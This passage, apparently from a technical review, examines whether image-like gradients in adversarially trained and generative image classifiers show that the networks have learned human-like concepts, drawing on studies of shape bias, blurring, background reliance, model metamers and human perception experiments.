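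Shape bias rises steadily with α, to about 0.7. The best setting lies near the middle only because Chang Ortega and colleagues measured the distance to human performance on a plot that also counts accuracy. The result for uncertainty might be explained without density. Cross-entropy penalises overconfidence heavily, so a network could come closer to the human labels just by giving less extreme probabilities. The comparison has no control in which the purely discriminative network's probabilities are made less extreme while its ranking of the classes stays the same.

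The exact positions of the peaks are also uncertain, because the researchers did only two training runs per setting for ImageNet and the rendered surfaces, and three for CIFAR-10. To make training on ImageNet practical, they fed the networks images compressed by an autoencoder that others had trained. So even at α = 0, the input had passed through a model that had learned to reconstruct photographs. The autoencoder's features agreed with people less well than the hybrid networks did, which suggests that the autoencoder isn't responsible for the gains.

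### Gradients and the regions people use

Of the six benchmarks, the one on diagnostic regions is the most relevant to image-like gradients, because its importance maps are themselves gradients. The researchers took the gradient of the network's energy with respect to the compressed image and used the derivatives of the autoencoder's decoder to turn it into a pixel map. The result is always a change that the decoder could make to a picture, so some of its structure would come from the decoder whatever the network had learned. All 11 settings share this advantage, so the comparison between them is still fair.

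At α = 0 the maps were diffuse and fragmented, unsurprisingly, because cross-entropy doesn't determine the part of the energy that all the logits share. The maps concentrated on the object at α = 0.3 but lost that focus with more weight on density. Even if image-like gradients come from density alone, more density training can make them agree less with people, because density covers the background too, whereas the participants marked only what helped them recognise the object. The labels let a gradient ignore the background, and they count for less as α grows.

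Chang Ortega and colleagues also took images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another and changed them with up to 20 Langevin steps along the energy gradient before classifying them. This raised the shape bias of networks with α of 0.3 or more and had almost no effect at α = 0. They left out α = 1 because that network had not learned to categorise. They describe the steps as weakening fine texture while preserving overall shape, but blurring does much the same, and they did not compare the two.

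### Images made to divide two classifiers

Good classifiers mostly agree with people and with each other on ordinary test images, so these images are little help in telling which classifier is more human-like. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, instead made images on which two classifiers disagree. They started from random noise and followed the gradient until one classifier detected, for example, a cat but no horse, while the other detected a horse but no cat. A person judging the resulting image must disagree with at least one of the classifiers.

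They did this for every pair among seven CIFAR-10 classifiers. Two groups of 30 people each rated how likely each of the ten categories was to be present in 420 of these images and 60 ordinary photographs. Because the procedure follows input gradients from noise, this is also a formal human test of the images those gradients produce. Most of the literature on image-like gradients lacks such a test. When both classifiers had ordinary training, people could not recognise any of the categories in the images.

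JEM, with 20 sampling steps applied to the input first, predicted the ratings best overall, followed by the two adversarially trained networks. It did significantly better than a network with the same architecture and ordinary training. On the synthetic images alone, though, JEM and the adversarially trained networks did not differ significantly. JEM's overall lead over them came from the photographs, on which a network pretrained on ImageNet did better than JEM. No classifier predicted a person's ratings as well as the average of the other people's ratings did.

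The scoring method should have favoured JEM on the synthetic images. Golan and colleagues converted each logit into a separate probability, so a classifier could give all ten categories a low probability, as people do with a meaningless picture. Unlike softmax probabilities, these change when all the logits shift together, and JEM was the only neural network they tested whose training controls that shift. The adversarially trained networks did about as well without that control, which is further evidence that the component common to all of a robust network's logits is not arbitrary.

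A density model can also classify images very differently from people. One of the seven classifiers estimated the density of each class by placing a small Gaussian around every training image. It came last on CIFAR-10, although in the team's similar experiment on handwritten digits it came second of nine, behind a more elaborate generative model. Human-likeness therefore seems to depend on whether the density model captures the structure of the images, which this simple method did only for digits.

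### Shape bias in large image generators

The most striking claims for generative classifiers come from much larger models. In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) turned three text-to-image generators, none of them trained as a classifier, into classifiers. Imagen and Stable Diffusion are diffusion models, while Parti generates an image piece by piece and gives an exact likelihood for the encoded image.

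Imagen had a shape bias of 99%, Stable Diffusion 93% and Parti 92%, compared with 96% for people and 21% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Imagen also had an error consistency with people of 0.31, the highest reported at the time. The researchers also gave ambiguous pictures, such as the drawing that looks like a duck or a rabbit, to Imagen, Stable Diffusion and Muse, a generator used in place of Parti because Parti can't edit images directly. All three models reconstructed each animal in the position where people see it. This result is suggestive, but it comes from only four pictures.

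Jaini and colleagues tested whether the noise used to train diffusion models causes their shape bias, and the results suggest that density modelling isn't necessary for it. They trained a ResNet-50 as an ordinary classifier on images with diffusion-style noise. Its shape bias rose from 21% to 57%, and to 78% when they also added noise to the test images. But in that last condition, its accuracy on the benchmark's distorted images fell from 0.56 to 0.43, and its error consistency, which measures how closely its mistakes match people's, fell from 0.21 to 0.18.

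Even the wording of the labels has a large effect on measured shape bias. CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, scored 57% when the researchers averaged over 80 phrasings of each label and 80% when they used only one. The generators also used a single phrasing, so in the fairer comparison Imagen leads CLIP by 19 points rather than 42.

All these figures are hard to interpret because shape bias is a ratio. It counts only the images that a network assigns to the correct shape or the correct texture, and gives the share assigned to the shape. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. When they let standard convolutional networks choose from all ImageNet labels, the networks identified the shape in only 4% of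 the test images and the texture in 21%. Anything that destroys texture will raise the score, even if the network gets no better at recognising shapes.

### Blurring the input of an ordinary classifier

Imagen's classifier shrinks every image to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, 2026) tested whether this loss of detail alone could make a classifier human-like. They took a large version of CLIP, which has no generative training, and without retraining it, either blurred its test images or shrank them to 64 by 64 pixels and enlarged them again. The table also gives the results for the three generators.

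| Classifier | Input width in pixels | Shape bias | Error consistency | Accuracy on distorted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 96% | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| Imagen | 64 | 99% | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| Stable Diffusion | 512 | 93% | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| Parti | 256 | 92% | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| CLIP | 224 | 60% | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| CLIP, shrunk and enlarged | 224, with the detail of 64 | 91% | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| CLIP, blurred | 224 | 96% | 0.37 | 0.72 |

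The 0.43 figure for agreement between people is a little higher than the 0.39 that Chang Ortega and colleagues use. By either figure, blurred CLIP comes closer to people than Imagen does.

Wolff and colleagues tuned the width of the blur on the benchmark, but the 64-pixel version, whose size Imagen's design fixes in advance, also beat Imagen on error consistency. They also offer an explanation from human vision. People in the benchmark saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds, and at such short exposures the eye and early visual system pass on little fine detail. A filter built from measurements of human contrast sensitivity at that duration gave an error consistency of 0.365, almost the same as the tuned blur.

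Some of the gain may come from lower accuracy. A model that is right more often than people are can't match all their mistakes, and blurring lowered CLIP's accuracy from 0.78 to the human level of 0.72. The experiment shows that removing detail is enough to produce Imagen's scores, but not that this is how Imagen got them. Still, it takes away the main reason for attributing those scores to the generative objective.

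Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, trained ordinary classifiers on images that imitate how sight develops from birth, with acuity, contrast sensitivity and colour vision improving over time. They tested the networks on sharp images, and one version reached a shape bias of 0.90 without modelling density. When they varied the components separately, blur alone raised shape bias only from 0.34 to 0.41, while limited contrast sensitivity raised it to 0.73.

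### What the density objective adds

The large generators provide little evidence that modelling density makes errors more human-like. Stable Diffusion and Parti both have lower error consistency than CLIP does on unblurred images. Imagen, the only one of the three that shrinks its input and so discards fine detail, has higher consistency, but CLIP exceeds it when given equally coarse images. Diffusion models also don't seem to judge similarity in a more human way. *An Analysis of Human Alignment of Latent Diffusion Models* (2024) tests how well a model's internal features predict which of three objects people choose as the odd one out. Chang Ortega and colleagues cite it as finding that diffusion models do no better than standard ImageNet classifiers.

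Adversarial training also makes errors more human-like. Jaini and colleagues report that training a ResNet-50 with an L2 radius of 3 raised error consistency from 0.178 to 0.239, about the level of Parti, a far larger model. *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training* (Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper, 2023) examines the accompanying rise in shape bias across several architectures and suggests an explanation based on spatial frequency, the fineness of detail in an image.

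That explanation can't be as simple as a built-in blur. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023) measured which frequencies of noise disrupt recognition. The networks were sensitive to a band two to four times as wide as the human one, and adversarial training made it wider still. The band's properties explained 51% of the differences in shape bias between networks, leaving about half unexplained.

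Blur accounts for more of Imagen's shape bias than of the other generators'. Shrinking the images closed 31 of the 39 percentage points between CLIP and Imagen, but it can't explain the shape biases of Stable Diffusion (93%) and Parti (92%). Those may come from density modelling, but they may also come from the models' language encoders, their training data or the use of a single phrasing for each label.

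The experiment with 11 settings is therefore the best evidence that the density objective itself has an effect. All its ImageNet networks received the same compressed images, so differences in input resolution can't explain why shape bias rose with α, or why error consistency was higher at intermediate values of α than at α = 0. The improvement in gloss ratings is also hard to explain by anything except the objective. But density training might work partly by teaching a network to ignore fine detail. If so, blurring the input of the α = 0 network should remove much of the difference. Chang Ortega and colleagues discuss the blurring result but do not report this test.

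## Do image-like gradients show that a network has learned concepts?

People see dogs and wheels in the gradients of robust networks. Whether this shows that the networks have learned what dogs and wheels are depends on how the gradients arise and on what it means to learn a concept.

### The case for shared concepts

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, argue that adversarial training encourages a network to use features similar to those people use. Small changes to the pixels don't affect what people see, and adversarial training makes the network ignore them too, so it shares more of people's invariances.

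Their evidence comes from the representation R(x), the list of values in the network's last hidden layer. They took two unrelated photographs, x₁ and x₂, and changed the first until its representation was as close as possible to that of the second:

minimise over δ: ‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖₂

With an ordinary network, the altered photograph still looked like x₁, although its representation was almost the same as that of x₂. With a robust network, it looked like x₂. In robust networks, changing an image to raise a single value in the representation also produced recognisable features, and the same feature appeared whichever image was used at the start.

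Some researchers in AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, draw a similar conclusion. The 2024 essay *ironing out the squiggles*, on the forum LessWrong, describes how attacks on a robust digit classifier erased part of the loop of a 9 to make a 7 or a 4. It concludes that the classifier appears to be "seeing the same digits we are". The essay relates this to a disagreement between the alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky expected networks trained by gradient descent to keep "weird squiggles", inputs that look normal but get the wrong label. Christiano thought that adversarial training would probably work, given enough data and a large enough network. The essay tentatively sides with Christiano but warns against treating the problem as solved.

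The natural abstraction hypothesis, a more general idea in alignment, is that very different learners will arrive at the same concepts because those concepts summarise the world efficiently. If it is right, image-like gradients might be an early sign of this convergence. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a 2026 post, defends a weaker version, in which learners converge when they face similar pressures in similar environments. It warns that such convergence can be real but "contingent and fragile". On this view, what adversarial training does to an image classifier may not carry over to a system trained in another way.

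### What would count as evidence

The question is testable if we define learning a concept by the network's behaviour. Under this definition, a network has learned the concept of a dog if its answer depends on the dog rather than on things that often appear with dogs, such as leads and grass, and if this remains true in new settings.

Image-like gradients are evidence for this only if they would be less likely in a network that lacked the concept. In terms of odds:

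odds given the gradients = prior odds × P(image-like | concept) / P(image-like | no concept)

Suppose that a network is as likely as not to have learned a human concept, and that 95% of networks with the concept have image-like gradients. If 10% of networks without it also have them, seeing such gradients raises the probability of the concept from 50% to about 90%. If 90% of networks without it have them, the probability rises only to about 51%. So the inference depends on how often networks without the concept have image-like gradients, as well as how often networks with it do.

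Some of Engstrom and colleagues' results are weak evidence by this standard. They also matched the representations of photographs from classes that were not in the training data, and even of structured random patterns, and the resulting images still resembled the targets. They take this as a sign that robust representations capture general features, but it also means that a network can support a recognisable reconstruction of something it has no category for.

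They also found that bringing a robust network's representation of x₁ close to that of x₂ required changing the image a great deal. Smoothness alone would produce this result. If a representation changes by at most K per unit of distance between images, then closing a gap of D between two representations requires moving the image a distance of at least D/K, whatever features the network uses. Smoothness doesn't explain as easily why the altered image ends up looking like x₂.

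### The by-product argument

The opposing view is that image-like gradients are a by-product of the training objective. The argument has three premises:

1. Robust training makes a network's gradient follow the density of images.
2. A gradient that follows the density of images looks like an image.
3. A network can fit this density without learning concepts.

If all three are true, a robust network would have image-like gradients whether or not it had learned concepts, so the gradients would be no evidence either way.

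It is doubtful that robust training fits the density, because adding the same function to every logit doesn't change its losses. But image-like gradients could still arise without learned concepts if another side effect of training, plausibly smoothness, produced them. Training gradients to follow a photograph's edges also gave them more visible structure, although an edge map doesn't identify the object.

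The gradients of some densities don't look like images, as the two-Gaussian example showed. But diffusion scores at moderate noise levels do, and robust gradients resemble those scores.

Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that logit gradients describe the implicit density, not the classifier that people want to interpret. They apply the same reasoning to two other tools. The first finds an image that maximises a logit, to show what the network responds to. In their reading, it finds a peak of the implicit density instead. The second deletes the pixels that a method rates as unimportant and checks that the logit hardly changes. Because a change in a logit is the logarithm of a density ratio, this check measures how much less probable the altered image is under the implicit density. They recommend measuring the change in accuracy or output probabilities instead, and advise against using logit gradients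 to interpret a classifier.

Their conclusion doesn't extend to the posterior gradient, because the label probabilities completely determine it. The loss gradients that Tsipras and colleagues plotted are posterior gradients, so at least some image-like gradients describe the classifier. Engstrom and colleagues' visualisations are less clear evidence. Each value in the last hidden layer contributes to every logit, with a separate weight for each. If those weights were all equal, the value's contribution would cancel in the softmax, so a recognisable feature in the representation may have little influence on the answer.

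Another reply draws on Srinivas and colleagues' argument that an optimal classifier's gradient highlights only the signal. Such a gradient would reflect what distinguishes dogs from other classes, not just what photographs look like. But if dogs appear on grass more often than cats do, grass is part of the signal too.

The premise that a network can fit the density without learning concepts can also be challenged, because fitting a density of images given a class involves learning about the class. A good density for photographs of dogs would have to make a five-legged dog improbable. If a network's implicit density is correct for every class, Bayes' rule makes its label probabilities correct as well. The gradients could then be a by-product of fitting a density, and the network could still have learned a great deal about dogs. But it would have learned about dogs as they appear in the training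 photographs, including whatever tends to appear with them.

### A watermark on one class

Suppose a classifier has to tell horses from cows, and every photograph of a horse comes from an agency that prints a watermark in the corner. Let o be the strength of a visible pattern that distinguishes the animals, and t the strength of the watermark, both measured along patterns of Euclidean length one. For horses, o has mean 1 and t has mean 1. For cows, o has mean −1 and t has mean 0. The standard deviations are 1 for o and 0.1 for t, and within each class the two are independent Gaussians. If horses and cows are equally common, the optimal classifier computes

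log p(horse|x) − log p(cow|x) = 2o + 100(t − 0.5)

Adding noise of standard deviation σ to both changes this to

2o / (1 + σ²) + (t − 0.5) / (0.01 + σ²)

The coefficients of o and t are the two components of this function's gradient, which has the same direction as the posterior gradient. The last two columns of the table show each classifier's accuracy on images without noise, first with the watermark on horses and then with it on cows instead.

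| Noise σ | Animal component | Watermark component | Accuracy, watermark on horses | Accuracy, watermark on cows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 100 | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.5 | 1.60 | 3.85 | 98.4% | 42.2% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 93.2% | 69.2% |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 90.5% | 75.4% |

At σ = 1, the watermark appears in the gradient as strongly as the animal, and it would probably be more conspicuous because it covers fewer pixels. This classifier is optimal for noisy images and has an image-like gradient, but it has not fully learned the concept. When the watermark moves to the cows, its accuracy falls to 69.2%, well below the 84.1% it could get from the animal alone.

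The logit gradient of a network that fitted the density of horse photographs would also draw the watermark. At noise level σ, the components of the score for horses are

( (1 − o) / (1 + σ²), (1 − t) / (0.01 + σ²) )

If σ = 1 and the picture shows neither the animal pattern nor the watermark, so that o = t = 0, the components are 0.5 and 0.99. The watermark therefore appears about twice as strongly as the animal in the score. In a photograph with an intact watermark, t is close to 1 and the score's watermark component nearly vanishes, because the watermark is already present. The posterior gradient would still show the watermark, so the two gradients can give opposite impressions of the same network.

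A watermark looks out of place, so an image-like gradient could help someone discover that the network relies on it. But if the horses stood in meadows and the cows in barns, the gradient might show a horse in a meadow, and many people would take this as a sign that the network understood the picture.

### Which pixels the gradient marks

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested whether the pixels with the largest logit gradients carry the most information about the class. They ranked each image's pixels by gradient size and made two datasets, one with only the top-ranked pixels and one with only the bottom-ranked ones. They trained a new network on each dataset and subtracted the accuracy with bottom-ranked pixels from the accuracy with top-ranked pixels. A positive difference means that large gradients mark the more informative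 pixels.

For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the pixels with the largest gradients were less informative than those with the smallest whenever the test kept fewer than 40% of the pixels. For robust networks they were more informative, and the difference grew with the radius used in adversarial training. Robust gradients therefore mark informative pixels, but the test doesn't distinguish an object from things that correlate with it, such as a watermark. The test may also favour image-like gradients, because the pattern of the remaining pixels can show an object's outline even if their colours carry little information.

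Shah and colleagues also built BlockMNIST, the dataset of digits and uninformative blocks that Yang and colleagues later used, so that they would know which part of each picture was relevant. Ordinary and robust networks both classified 99.99% of test pictures correctly, and blanking out the uninformative block changed almost none of their predictions, so both relied on the digit. Yet the robust networks' gradients highlighted only the digit, while the ordinary networks' gradients also highlighted the block. A messy gradient is therefore poor evidence that a network relies on the wrong part of a picture. The robust networks' gradients are consistent with the density explanation, because the score would also be close to zero on an intact block.

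Shah and colleagues attribute the ordinary networks' gradients to "feature leakage", in which a gradient also marks places where the digit appears in other pictures. When they always put the digit at the top, these gradients highlighted only the digit.

Shah and colleagues reproduced the effect with inputs of ten numbers. One of the first five is +1 or −1, depending on the class, and the other nine are zero. Adding up the first five numbers classifies every input correctly, and the gradient of this sum is equally large on all five. They prove that a very wide network with one hidden layer can separate the classes by the largest possible margin and still spread its gradient evenly over these five numbers. In their experiment, an ordinary network's gradient was spread this way, while an adversarially trained network's gradient was large only on the number that gave the class.

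The robust network was trained against attacks that change each number by up to 0.35. Such an attack can shift the sum by 5 × 0.35 = 1.75, enough to reverse its sign. But the number that gives the class still has a size of at least 0.65, and no other number exceeds 0.35. A network that responds only to large values therefore stays correct, and its gradient marks only the right number. In this example, robustness makes the gradient cleaner without a density model or any new knowledge of the classes.

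### Reliance on backgrounds

The behavioural definition requires a network to use the object rather than its correlates. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found that adversarial training often makes networks worse at this. They begin with linear regression in which the label depends only on core features, but spurious features are correlated with them. Ordinary training finds the true weights θ* and ignores the spurious features. L2 adversarial training uses the spurious features too, because an attacker could otherwise concentrate the whole perturbation budget on the core features.

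Their formula for the adversarial loss depends only on the average squared error and the length of the weight vector. Setting its derivative to zero gives weights of the form

θ = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Σθ*

where Σ is the covariance of the features and λ grows with the strength of the attack. Take one core and one spurious feature, each with variance 1 and with a correlation of 0.8, and let θ* = (1, 0). At λ = 0.5 the weights are (0.53, 0.25), and as λ grows their direction approaches (1, 0.8). These are the covariances of the two features with the label. Robust training thus turns the gradient away from what determines the label and toward whatever is correlated with it. In the two-Gaussian example, the same kind of change made the gradient look more like the visible pattern.

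In the watermark example, noise reduced the classifier's reliance on the spurious feature. The watermark varied so little that the noise-free classifier treated it as near-certain evidence, and noise destroys that kind of evidence first. Backgrounds, by contrast, are usually large and varied, which makes them harder to erase with a small perturbation.

Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 ResNets adversarially trained on ImageNet, ten against L2 attacks and ten against attacks that limit the change to each pixel. On ImageNet-9, they compared accuracy when objects were pasted onto backgrounds from the same class and onto random backgrounds. The gap was larger than for ordinary networks in nine of the ten L2 networks and five of the ten pixel-limited ones. For the ResNet-50 trained with an L2 radius of 5, random backgrounds reduced accuracy by 18.9% in relative terms, compared with 9.7% for the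 ordinary version. On Waterbirds, where they retrained only the last layer, the accuracy gap between usual and misleading backgrounds was larger than for ordinary networks in all the L2 networks and 60% of the pixel-limited ones.

Robust networks also lost more of their accuracy than ordinary ones on ObjectNet, which consists of photographs of household objects in unusual positions and places. They did not lose more on blurred or noisy ImageNet pictures, which keep the usual link between object and background. This suggests that the extra loss on ObjectNet comes from breaking that link, although ObjectNet also changes the viewpoint and rotation of the objects.

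These results are the most direct evidence that image-like gradients don't show a network has learned concepts. L2 adversarial training reliably makes gradients more image-like, and here it usually made networks depend more on backgrounds. But even the network with the 18.9% drop kept more than four fifths of its accuracy on random backgrounds, so it must have recognised most objects from the objects themselves. And the gradient penalty that Yang and colleagues tested made hair-colour predictions less dependent on gender, so robust training doesn't always make networks rely more on misleading correlations.

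In an experiment similar to the watermark case, Moayeri and colleagues gave most CIFAR-10 images in five classes a slight red tint and most images in the other five a slight green one, then trained networks on them. The more reliably the tint indicated the class, the more accurate the networks were under attack, provided that the test images had the same tints. Raising one colour channel by 4 brightness levels in all 1,024 pixels changes the image by an L2 distance of 0.5, the usual attack radius on CIFAR-10, so a tint that people would hardly notice can be a very robust feature.

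### Images that a network treats as the same

A concept also determines which things count as alike. If a network's internal values are the same for a photograph of a dog and a patch of static, its category is far wider than the human one. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) searched for such images in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They started from noise and followed the gradient until a chosen layer had nearly the same values as it did for a natural photograph. People then assigned each of the resulting images, called model metamers, to one of 16 categories.

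Engstrom and colleagues' argument has a gap. Adversarial training makes a network ignore some changes that people also ignore, but as Feather and colleagues point out, the network may still ignore other changes that people would notice.

For ordinary networks, metamers from the last layers mostly looked like noise, and people recognised them at close to chance level. Adversarial training made them significantly more recognisable, but training with random perturbations of the same size did not. Still, every robust network had some late-layer metamers that people couldn't recognise, even though choosing from 16 options made the task easier. Robust networks therefore share more of people's invariances than ordinary networks do, as Engstrom and colleagues argue, but they also have some that people lack.

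Among adversarially trained networks, greater robustness did not reliably make the metamers easier to recognise. Across 25 such networks, the correlation between robustness and how well people recognised the metamers was 0.31, which was not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were about equally robust. One had filters that prevent distortion when the network shrinks its internal images, and the other had a first stage modelled on the primate visual cortex. People recognised the metamers of the version with filters much more often, so recognisability depends on more than robustness.

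Metamers are imperfect evidence about a network's concepts because the search for them follows the network's own gradient. A noisy gradient could lead to a noisy image even if the network also treated many recognisable images as the same. Feather and colleagues found that penalising rough images during the search made an ordinary network's metamers more recognisable, though less so than adversarial training did. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) explores a network's invariances without gradients. For late layers of ordinary networks, other networks classified the resulting images far more accurately than they classified metamers. Ordinary networks may therefore have more human-like categories than their gradients suggest, although that comparison relied on classification by networks, not people.

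Some of the mismatch is also specific to each network. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) confirms that late-layer metamers of single networks are unrecognisable, but reports natural-looking ones when the search matches several networks at once. This fits the idea that different learners partly converge on the same categories. It also means that the images from any one network mix those shared categories with features specific to that network.

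### Changes that people can see

The best evidence for the inference comes from an experiment on human perception. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used ResNet-50 networks to alter photographs of animals and showed each result to online participants for 200 milliseconds. The participants then chose one of nine categories, such as dog, bird or crab. The largest changes had an L2 norm of 30, which is about 20 brightness levels out of 255 for each of the image's 150,528 numbers if spread evenly. Random changes of this size don't affect people's answers.

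Image changes that fooled an ordinary network had almost no effect on people. With a network trained at an L2 radius of 3, changes of length 30 led people to give an answer other than the original category about 90% of the time. When the team targeted a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by guessing. Blending in part of a real photograph of the target animal, within the same limit, had no such effect.

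If a robust network had relied mainly on something that merely accompanies an animal, such as a watermark, an attack would mostly have changed that, and people would still have reported the original animal. People are more likely to report the target if the network responds to features that they also use, so their answers are evidence about whether it has learned concepts. The result partly carried over to other starting photographs. People chose the target 51% of the time when the photographs showed the same categories but came from a different source, and 55% of the time when they were arbitrary pictures from the internet.

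However, the experiment shows that visible animal features can change the network's answer, but it doesn't rule out that backgrounds can too. A robust network could pass this test and still lose accuracy on random backgrounds, as Moayeri and colleagues found. The fixed list of answers may also make the changes seem more convincing than they are. When the starting image was pure noise, people chose the target 70% of the time, even though the pictures for some categories often weren't convincing. People also typically needed changes about twice as large as a second robust network did to be misled equally often, so their perception still differs from the network's. Repeating the experiment with a network known to rely on a shortcut, such as the colour tints, would show whether people's answers still change.

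Wei Dai, commenting on *ironing out the squiggles*, objects that adversarial training is "merely patching symptoms" by making a network rely less on certain features. Moayeri and colleagues' results give this some support, since a network can stop using fragile details and rely more on backgrounds. Dai also questions adversarial training's assumption that every image within a set distance of a photograph should get the same label. Gaziv and colleagues found that changing an image by an L2 distance of 30 can make people see one animal as another. Adversarial training with a radius that large would teach a network to give some images labels that most people would reject.
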